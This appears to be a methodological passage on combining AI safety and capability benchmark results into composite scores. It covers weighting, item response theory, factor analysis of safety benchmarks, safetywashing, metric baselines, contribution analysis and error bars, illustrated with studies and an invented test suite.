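Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models on benchmark *b*. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a score on it, and recency reflects how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark that separates the leaders well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.054. The weight controls how far a head-to-head comparison on that benchmark can move a model's rating.

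This rule doesn't require anyone to judge what matters, which is both its appeal and its main fault. A bank cares a lot about regulatory compliance, but few developers publish results on compliance tests, so those tests lose most of their weight. Hudson acknowledges this and recommends internal testing for such areas. Developers also have some say in the weights because they choose which results to publish.

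Weighting each test by the spread of scores among the ten best models would be a poor choice for safety. A safety test that most models pass is less useful for ranking the leaders, but failing it is just as serious. Suppose that ten models each refuse 99 percent of weapons requests. The spread among the ten best is then close to zero, so the test gets almost no weight, and an eleventh model that refused only 60 percent would lose almost nothing in its composite score.

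The elaborate weights changed Hudson's rankings only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the uniform-weight rankings, averaged over four banking domains. Individual models could still move noticeably. When Hudson weighted by discrimination alone, one of the top ten models for IT management shifted by four places.

The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, including those that come from a statistical method. In its technology index, patents get 17 percent of the weight under factor analysis, a statistical method based on which indicators vary together, and 9 percent when experts compare the indicators in pairs. South Korea ranks fifth under the first method and second under the other.

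Hudson's weights also change as new models and results appear, so a model's rating can change even if the model has not. This is reasonable for someone choosing a model today, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has improved should use the same weights before and after.

### Letting gains offset losses

To show how far an ordinary average lets high scores offset low ones, the OECD compares two countries with scores of 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

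$$G=\prod_k p_k^{\,w_k}$$

With equal weights, the first country's geometric mean is 2.14 and the second's is 6. Adding one point to the second indicator raises the first country's score by 19 percent and the second country's by 4 percent. The geometric mean therefore rewards improvement in the weakest areas, though less sharply than the harmonic mean does.

Another method measures how far a model is from perfect. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, use it to combine safety *x* and capability *y*, both between 0 and 1:

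$$1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}}$$

A model that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.5 on the other has the same ordinary average as a model that scores 0.7 on both, but under this formula it gets 0.64 and the balanced model gets 0.70. Because the formula squares each shortfall, one large shortfall lowers the score more than two moderate ones. Li and colleagues chose it to make it harder for developers to climb the leaderboard by improving capability and neglecting safety.

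All of these rules can combine the five categories of the invented suite, each with equal weight:

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 86.0 | 87.6 | +1.6 |
| Geometric mean | 85.6 | 87.5 | +1.9 |
| Distance to ideal | 83.9 | 87.0 | +3.1 |
| Minimum | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Weapons floor of 85 | pass | fail | |

The rules that favour balance all make the update look better than the ordinary average does, even though the weapons score fell. They reward improvement in the weakest category, which was harassment before the update. The minimum rises from 70 to 80 because weapons, at 80, is now the weakest category. None of these formulas accounts for how dangerous each category is.

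The geometric mean is much lower than the arithmetic mean when one score is very low. If the weapons score had fallen to 10, the arithmetic mean would have been 73.6 and the geometric mean 57.7. But when scores are between 70 and 90, the two means are nearly the same, and the weights matter more than the type of mean. With the company's importance weights, the geometric mean falls from 87.8 to 85.7, almost the same drop as in the weighted arithmetic mean.

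The OECD considers both kinds of mean unsuitable for goals that must not offset each other. It suggests comparing the alternatives on one indicator at a time and adding up the weights of the indicators on which each does better. The updated model does better on harassment, the old one does better on drugs and weapons, and they tie on the other two categories, so with equal weights the old model wins by two to one. Because this method uses only the order of the scores, the two points lost on drugs count as much as the twenty gained on harassment, which is hard to defend when the loss on drugs amounts to two responses.

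### Floors and gates

A floor is easier to explain. If the company requires at least 85 on weapons, the old model passes with 90 and the updated one fails with 80, regardless of their harassment scores. The floor has to be specific to weapons, because a floor of 80 for every category would have failed the old model on harassment and passed the updated one.

A floor is reliable only if it is based on enough prompts. With 50 weapons prompts, a floor of 85 percent allows seven failures. A model whose true rate is 90 percent would fail by bad luck about one time in eight, and a model whose true rate is 80 percent would pass about one time in five. With 500 prompts, either mistake would happen less than once in a hundred tests. A floor also doesn't distinguish among models that pass, so a company would still want a composite or the separate category scores to compare them.

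Some evaluators adjust the weights slightly and list serious failures separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives medical safety 1.25 times the weight of most other criteria. This raises safety's share of the score from 14.3 percent under equal weights to only 16.7 percent, so an answer that got zero for safety and full marks elsewhere would still score 83 percent. The paper also records critical failures separately, which offers much more protection than the extra weight.

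*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter gates. It evaluates the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. Each piece of advice has to pass checks on its format and evidence, the model's understanding of the hazard, the model's authority to propose the action, and the action's likely physical consequences. Advice that fails any of these checks gets no overall score and drops out of the ranking. A model may correctly diagnose a cooling failure and still fail because it recommends a step that breaks the plant's procedures. People still have to write the limits for each plant, and the first release covers only two plants.

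Giving failed advice no score has a different effect from giving it a zero. Zhou and colleagues give a task zero if the finished file fails any check of basic usability, and Murali and colleagues do the same to a response that contains a prohibited term. Good results on other items can offset those zeros in the average. Excluding failures prevents that, but if someone averages only the remaining scores, a model that fails nine cases out of ten and does well on the tenth could look excellent. Reports of such an average should therefore include the failure rate.

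## Checking whether different tests measure different things

Suppose a company reports that its new model improved on five safety benchmarks. If all five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, a model that has become stricter will improve on all five. Five gains are better evidence of a real change than a single gain, which could come from chance or from the wording of one test, but they are poor evidence that the model changed in more than one way. If the company adds a sixth benchmark, on needless refusals of harmless requests, and weights all six equally, the first five still have five sixths of the weight. A stricter model that gains 6 points on each of the five and loses 20 on the sixth raises its average by 1.7 points.

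Benchmark names are an unreliable guide to such overlaps. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. The names of the benchmarks in a suite may therefore not show how many separate abilities it measures.

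### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from human testing. It starts from a table of which test-takers passed which items, and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. In a common version, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 pass with probabilities of 38 and 62 percent. If the discrimination is 3, the probabilities are 18 and 82 percent, so the item separates the two models much better.

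*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, found that items' discrimination, or how well they separate models, varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. Passing a highly discriminating item raises a model's ability estimate more, so the estimate is also a weighted score. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different items. Like Hudson's weights for financial benchmarks, these weights reflect discrimination, not how much harm a failure would do.

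An item may also depend on more than one ability. With two, the formula becomes

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+d)}}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the item's discriminations for the two abilities and $d$ is how easy it is. A high value of one ability can make up for a low value of the other, much as a person can recognise a friend by voice when the light is bad. (The example is adapted from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).) Suppose a question about stereotypes has a discrimination of 1.5 for reasoning and 0.5 for avoiding bias, with $d=0$. A model with both abilities at 0 passes half the time. If an update raises only its reasoning, by 1, it passes 82 percent of the time. Its score on the bias test has gone up, and it is exactly as biased as before.

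To decide how many abilities a set of items measures, researchers fit statistical models with one, two, three or more abilities to some of the responses and compare how well each model predicts the rest. They compare predictions on held-out responses because adding abilities nearly always improves the fit to the responses used for fitting.

### Different abilities inside one benchmark

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this test to HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. They had results for 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best version that assumed one ability had a prediction error of 0.322 on the hidden responses, and a version that assumed a separate ability for each kind of request had an error of 0.258. Abilities on direct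 and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. Ability on copyright requests correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reciting a song depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (errors of 0.278 and 0.293).

Copyright makes up a quarter of the items in HarmBench. A developer who raised the pass rate on those items from 50 to 90 percent would add 10 points to the overall score without changing how the model handles requests about weapons or cybercrime. The improvement could be legally valuable to the company, but few readers would guess that a ten-point gain on a benchmark of harmful behaviour came entirely from copyright.

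Combining the three kinds of request into one score can also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items, but they differed on only one when matched separately on each kind of request. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from the combined score, although matching on narrower abilities can also hide real differences between developers.

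HarmBench has unusual influence on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which averages five benchmarks. On three of the other four, models pass between 92 and 94 percent of items on average. Those three can hardly change the ranking, so the effective weights of HarmBench and its copyright items are probably well above their stated weights.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for overlaps between whole benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, two explained 69 percent, and three 77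 percent.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How evaluators mark responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two tests measure nearly the same thing. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately related to it (0.65).

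Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that an equal-weight average of the eight benchmarks gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A developer could raise the average by making the model refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. They recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any composite.

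OR-Bench-Hard can be reversed so that refusals raise the score, as they do on the other refusal tests. With the original scoring, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking from an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. With the reversed scoring, the correlation was 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it gives a model points for refusing harmless requests, so it would be a bad target for developers.

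The factors may also reflect how evaluators mark the responses, since the benchmarks fall into the same three groups by marking method (last column of the table). Desai and colleagues found that sharing a marking format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. "Contextual harm" may therefore partly reflect whether models happen to use one of the set phrases when they refuse. Marking can't fully explain the factors, though, because OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench both use a language model as a judge but rank models in nearly opposite orders.

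### Safety scores that track capability

All eight of those benchmarks concern safety, so the analysis could not directly compare safety with general capability. *BenchMIRT*, published by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, makes that comparison. It covers 100 open-weight models and 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety, with more than 34,000 questions in total. Ai2 fitted the version of item response theory that allows for several abilities, without telling the software which benchmark was which, and found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. The table reverses the sign of Ai2's safety scale so that positive numbers mean safer.

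| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (lack of dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

An equal-weight average of the ten safety benchmarks would give a fifth of the weight to BBQ and WMDP, which mostly track reasoning. Better reasoning tends to raise one score and lower the other, so the two changes could largely cancel out in the average, hiding both. A single benchmark can also mix safety and reasoning. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 250 are harmless prompts that depend more on reasoning than on safety.

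A plain average is still a reasonable way to predict how a model will do on more of the same mixture of questions. It was slightly better than Ai2's method at ranking models by how well they would do on a random set of held-out items. Ai2's method was better at predicting whether a model would pass a particular unseen question, with 79 percent accuracy against 70 percent for a simpler method based on the model's overall benchmark score.

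Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had raised the capability problem two years earlier in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis to compute a capability score for each of 26 chat models from twelve benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' safety scores. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure the two safety tests looked like additional capability tests. The correlation was −0.31 for resistance to human-written jailbreaks and −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability, which lets developers present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, a practice they call safetywashing.

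BBQ's two types of question measure different things. The correlation between BBQ scores and capability was 0.77 on questions whose answer is in the text and −0.37 on questions where the text is ambiguous.

A safety gain that correlates highly with capability can still help users, for example when a model tells fewer falsehoods because it knows more. But the gain isn't evidence that the developer did anything for safety beyond building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that building stronger models won't solve by itself.

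### Always answering "unsafe"

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The official score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records labeled unsafe that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that are labeled unsafe).

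A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is $p$, the share of records that really are unsafe. Therefore

$$F_1=\frac{2\times p\times 1}{p+1}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the 571 records are unsafe. With $p=0.527$, the formula gives a score of 1.054/1.527, or 0.690, for a program that labels every record unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly labeled 97 percent of the safe records as safe and scored 0.702, barely more than the program. If 90 percent of the records were unsafe, the program would score 0.947.

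The choice of metric also determines how much R-Judge looks like a capability test. These are its rank correlations with two tests of knowledge, from the same labels by 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe, and balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall. Neither metric rewards always answering "unsafe", which scores 0 on specificity and 0.5 on balanced accuracy. However, always answering "safe" scores 1 on specificity, the highest possible score.

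In AgentHarm, another of the four, agents attempt harmful tasks, and those that try and fail count as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, 0.89, but the lowest specificity on R-Judge, 0.04. It was also one of the weakest on GPQA, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. But AgentHarm does seem to measure something besides capability. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a claim about that behaviour, not about safety in general.

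### Sharing weight among near-duplicates

An evaluator who finds two nearly identical tests could delete one, or average their scores before computing the composite. Either way, the evaluator has to choose a cutoff for "nearly identical". *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a gradual method instead. Every test keeps some weight, similar tests get similar weights, and adding a near-copy of one test hardly changes the weights of tests unlike it.

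The evaluator chooses a radius and a way to measure distance between tests. Each test covers all the points within that radius of it. For each covered point, the evaluator divides one vote equally among the tests that cover it. A test's weight is its share of all the votes.

Suppose two refusal tests lie on a line at 0 and 0.2, and a truthfulness test lies at 10. With a radius of 1, each test covers a stretch of length 2. The refusal tests' stretches overlap by 1.8, so each test gets 0.2 for the part it covers alone plus 0.9 for half of the overlap, or 1.1. The truthfulness test gets the full 2. Dividing by the total of 4.2 gives weights of 26, 26 and 48 percent.

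If an update raises both refusal scores by 10 points and leaves truthfulness unchanged, an equal-weight average of the three rises by 6.7 points. The clone-robust average rises by 5.2. Before the evaluator added the second refusal test, the average would have risen by 5.0, so the near-copy makes little difference to the clone-robust average.

The result depends on the radius and the distance measure. With a radius of 0.1, the refusal tests no longer overlap, and each of the three tests gets a third of the weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the evaluator choose the distance measure, a choice that can be contentious for safety tests. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate at about −0.7. If distance is one minus the correlation, they are 1.7 apart and needless refusals get their own weight. If the evaluator ignores the minus sign, they are 0.3 apart and may have to share weight. Keeping the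 sign seems better for a safety composite, because answering a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one are different failures that hurt different people.

A test can also differ from the others without being important. The clone-robust method would give a large weight to a test of an odd but harmless habit because no other test resembles it. An evaluator can avoid this by first setting weights for broad groups of tests based on their importance, then using the method only within each group.

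### New models can break old correlations

All these correlations describe the models that researchers happened to test. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

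Item response theory needs many test-takers, but AI evaluations have few models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the methods that can handle large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models is small or unevenly distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw this in their own data. They split their models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination, or 68 percent after a statistical correction that restrains extreme values. They also found either two or three factors across the eight benchmarks, depending on the criterion, though every criterion ruled out a single factor.

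The method also usually assumes that two items have nothing in common beyond the abilities they test. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Items that share a passage or a trick provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated items.

A correlation that holds across hundreds of models can still fail for a new one. Stronger models have so far had more of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP tests for, but developers also use WMDP to check whether they can remove that knowledge. A developer who removed it without weakening the model elsewhere would break the pattern. Models with the same estimated abilities can also behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that were too close for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark, yet the two models in each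 pair disagreed on a median of 1,052 items.

Near-duplicate tests are worth keeping and reporting separately, even when they share one weight in the composite, because their scores can diverge. If a developer trains a model on prompts like those in HarmBench, the model's HarmBench score may rise while its SORRY-Bench score does not change. An evaluator who had dropped SORRY-Bench as redundant would miss this difference.

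## Tracing a gain to the tasks that produced it

When a composite is a weighted average with fixed weights, a category's contribution to a change in the composite is its weight times its own change:

$$c_k=w_k\,\big(p_k^{\text{after}}-p_k^{\text{before}}\big)$$

The contributions add up to the change in the composite. In the invented suite's pooled average, harassment contributes 0.50 × 20, or 10 points. Drugs and weapons take away 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves the gain of 9.3. The other weights give different contributions from the same responses:

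| Category | Pooled average | Category average | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | +10.0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| Fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weapons | −0.5 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Total | +9.3 | +1.6 | −2.2 |

For other kinds of mean, an evaluator can change one category at a time and recompute the composite, but the separate effects may not sum to the composite's total change. In the equal-weight geometric mean, the effects are +4.4, −0.4 and −2.0, which sum to 2.0, while the composite rises by 1.9.

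A category with a large change can still contribute little. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested whether AI agents do better when they have "Skills", folders of written instructions and scripts for a type of work. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, three times with Skills and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Multiplying each domain's change by its share of the 87 tasks gives its contribution:

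| Domain | Tasks | Change (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | +28.8 | 4.6 |
| Media and content | 5 | +24.1 | 1.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | +18.9 | 1.5 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | +15.7 | 2.5 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | +14.2 | 1.5 |
| Office work | 14 | +12.6 | 2.0 |
| Software engineering | 16 | +11.6 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | +9.7 | 0.9 |

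Media tasks improved twice as much as software engineering tasks but contributed less to the total, because there were only five of them.

### Measuring concentration

Dividing harassment's contribution by the total gain gives 10.0/9.3, or 108 percent. In the category average, the same calculation gives 250 percent for harassment and −125 percent for weapons. Such shares grow without limit as gains and losses come closer to cancelling out, so they are a poor measure of how much each category mattered. It is better to ignore the signs and divide by the sum of the sizes:

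$$s_k=\frac{|c_k|}{\sum_j |c_j|}$$

For the pooled average, the sizes sum to 10.7. Harassment accounts for 93 percent of that total, weapons for 5 percent and drugs for 2 percent. The signs still belong in the report, because a 93 percent share could equally come from a loss.

The squares of these shares add up to 0.88. Economists use the same kind of sum to measure how concentrated a market is. The inverse of the sum, 1.14, is an effective number of categories. If all five categories had contributed equally, the sum would have been 0.2 and the effective number 5.

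For a pooled average, however, 3.1 is a better comparison than 5. That would have been the effective number if every category had improved by the same number of points, because harassment has half of the prompts and would still have contributed half of the gain. The gap between 5 and 3.1 comes from the weights, and the gap between 3.1 and 1.14 reflects how unevenly the categories changed. The effective number also depends on how the categories are drawn. With the same responses, splitting harassment into two halves that each gained 20 points would double the effective number to 2.3.

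The SkillsBench gain looks broad by domain but much more concentrated by task. The effective number of domains is 6.3 out of eight, compared with 7.1 if every task had improved equally. But the ten tasks with the largest gains account for 46 percent of the total gain, though they are only 11 percent of the tasks. They improved by 67 points on average, and the pass rate on one of them rose from 1.9 to 94.4 percent.

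The share of the gain that comes from the top *k* tasks is easy to understand, but the top ten always look better than average because they are chosen for their large gains. Averaging the gain over the remaining tasks is a useful check. Scores on the other 77 SkillsBench tasks rose by about 10 points on average, so the agents benefited beyond the top ten, though by less than the headline gain.

Counting wins, losses and ties adds information that averages leave out. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks got worse. The two largest losses were 7.4 points each, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could well be due to chance. In the invented suite, one category improved, two got worse and two stayed the same, so the median change is zero. Seeing that next to "+9.3" would at least prompt readers to ask why the two figures differ. But counts ignore the size of each change, so they can't replace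 the contributions.

### Leave-one-out tests

A leave-one-out test removes one category and recomputes the composite before and after. Without harassment, the pooled average falls from 90.0 to 88.6. If $\Delta$ is the original change, the change without category $k$ is

$$\Delta_{-k}=\frac{\Delta-c_k}{1-w_k}$$

which gives (9.3 − 10.0)/0.5, or −1.4. The division is needed because the remaining categories take over the missing weight. Without fraud, which didn't change at all, the gain rises from 9.3 to 11.6. Removing any category except harassment leaves a gain of more than 10 points, so the conclusion that the model became safer depends on harassment alone.

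Removing one category at a time can miss a gain that two similar tasks share. For example, in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted programming exercises into ten categories by type of solution and trained six language models on each category separately, producing 60 variants. They compared each variant with its original model on five question-answering tasks: ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA (mostly school-level questions), FinQA (financial reports), LegalBench (law) and MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations).

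All 60 of Yu and colleagues' variants improved the average of the five tasks, but only 35 improved every task. Leaving out ARC-Challenge reduced the number with a higher average from 60 to 57, and leaving out ScienceQA reduced it to 56. Leaving out any one of the other three made no difference. Leaving out both ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA reduced the number to 45, so leaving out only one task at a time would have made the result look more robust than it was.

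| Model | Mean change, five tasks | Mean change, other three tasks | Variants with a gain on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.79 | +1.85 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.39 | +0.77 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +2.26 | +1.95 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.45 | +0.86 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.55 | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +0.47 | −0.57 | 0 of 10 |

The average gain across all 60 variants was 1.65 points. ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA carried 40 percent of the weight but contributed about 1.16 points (71 percent) of the gain. Four of the models still show a gain when these two tasks are excluded. All ten Qwen1.5-7B variants improved with the two tasks included, but none improved without them.

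The 60 results are also not fully independent, because all ten variants of a model share one baseline. If that baseline happened to be low, all ten would look better. This part of the study used only one training run per variant, so it can't show how much the counts would vary between runs.

### Changes in the test

A composite can rise because the evaluator changed the test. Suppose that the invented company drops half of its harassment prompts before testing the updated model, and that this doesn't change either model's pass rate in any category. The company would report a rise from 80.0 to 89.1. But the old model would have scored 83.3 on the smaller set, because harassment was its weakest category. By that comparison, 3.3 points of the rise came from dropping the prompts and 5.7 from the model.

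The split depends on the order of the comparison. The updated model scores 89.3 on the original prompts, so the company could also attribute 9.3 points to the model and −0.2 to the prompts. Averaging the two answers gives a split that doesn't depend on the order:

$$\Delta=\sum_k \bar w_k\,\Delta p_k+\sum_k \bar p_k\,\Delta w_k$$

Here $\bar w_k$ and $\bar p_k$ are the weight and the pass rate, each averaged over its before and after values. The first sum is the gain due to the model (7.5 points), and the second is the gain due to the prompts (1.6 points). Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. The method only works for categories that appear in both versions of the test, since a new category has no earlier pass rate. Running both models on the same prompts is simpler and avoids this problem, as long as the old model is still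 available.

Test settings can determine whether a gain appears. Yu and colleagues also trained each of their six models on five mixtures of exercises and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When answers were limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), 16 of the 30 trained models beat their originals. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 6 did. The higher limit alone raised the original Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76.3 to 91.1 percent, and all five of its trained versions went from beating it to scoring below it. A company that had used only the lower limit would have reported a gain in mathematics for that model, when the gain might have been in fitting answers into 256 tokens.

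### Tasks near their ceiling

A task that starts at 98 percent can gain at most two points, so a small contribution doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalized gain, the share of the remaining room that the model gained:

$$g=\frac{p^{\text{after}}-p^{\text{before}}}{1-p^{\text{before}}}$$

With the same agent software, GPT-5.5 improved from 51.5 to 67.3 percent when given Skills, and MiniMax M2.7 improved from 18.1 to 34.9 percent. MiniMax M2.7 gained one percentage point more, but GPT-5.5 closed 33 percent of the gap between its original score and 100 percent, while MiniMax M2.7 closed 21 percent.

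On a safety test, the normalized gain is the relative fall in unsafe responses. In the invented suite, harassment failures fell by 67 percent. Weapons failures doubled from five to ten, which is a normalized gain of −100 percent. The gain would also be −100 percent if the share of safe responses dropped from 99 to 98 percent, which is one more failure in a test of 100 prompts. Reporting the number of failures is less misleading for categories where almost all responses are safe.

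Sorting a model's remaining failures by cause shows where further gains could come from. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. If that share held for a model that scored 97 percent, perfect vision would add about 2.2 points, and fixing every other weakness would add about 0.8.

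Like a contribution, a share of errors depends on both the number of prompts and how often models fail them. If half of the prompts tested visual perception, a share of 73 percent would mean that models failed those prompts 2.7 times as often as the others. If 73 percent of the prompts tested it, the same share would mean that models failed them no more often than the rest. The error count is useful to a developer who wants a higher score on this test, but comparing abilities requires the failure rates.

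Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. An update that only gave models more time to reason could therefore raise the composite score while leaving most visual perception errors, the largest group, uncorrected.

### Error bars for each category

A breakdown by category leaves fewer prompts behind each number, so chance matters more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that the evaluator could have asked. For pass-or-fail questions, the standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary by chance, is

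$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two versions answer independent sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$. For harassment, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the 20-point gain is about 8 standard errors. Researchers usually consider a difference of more than two standard errors unlikely to be due to chance. The weapons score fell from 45 safe responses out of 50 to 40, a loss of 10 points with a standard error of 7.1, or 1.4 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4.

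The composites also have error bars. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\text{SE}_k^2}$, where $\text{SE}_k$ is the standard error of the change in category $k$.

| Composite | Change | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | +9.3 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Category average | +1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Importance-weighted score | −2.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

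Only the pooled gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. The other two composites give more weight to weapons, the category with the fewest prompts. About 85 percent of the variance in the importance-weighted change comes from those 50 prompts. The company considers weapons the most important category but has measured it least precisely. It should write more weapons prompts, because going back to the pooled average would only hide this imprecision.

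A power calculation, which Miller recommends doing before a test, shows how many prompts it needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5 percent level, each version must answer roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent, that is 7.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200. With 50 prompts, the chance of detecting it is only about 30 percent. "No significant change on weapons" would then be weak reassurance, because a test this small would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate.

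### Paired and clustered prompts

Evaluators normally give both versions the same prompts, which allows a paired test. They subtract one result from the other on each prompt and compute the standard error of those differences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s_A-s_B)}{n}}$$

The paired standard error is usually smaller than the unpaired one, because two models tend to do badly on the same prompts. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. A company with the item-level results can get this extra precision without collecting more data, but a reader who has only the two percentages can't calculate the paired error.

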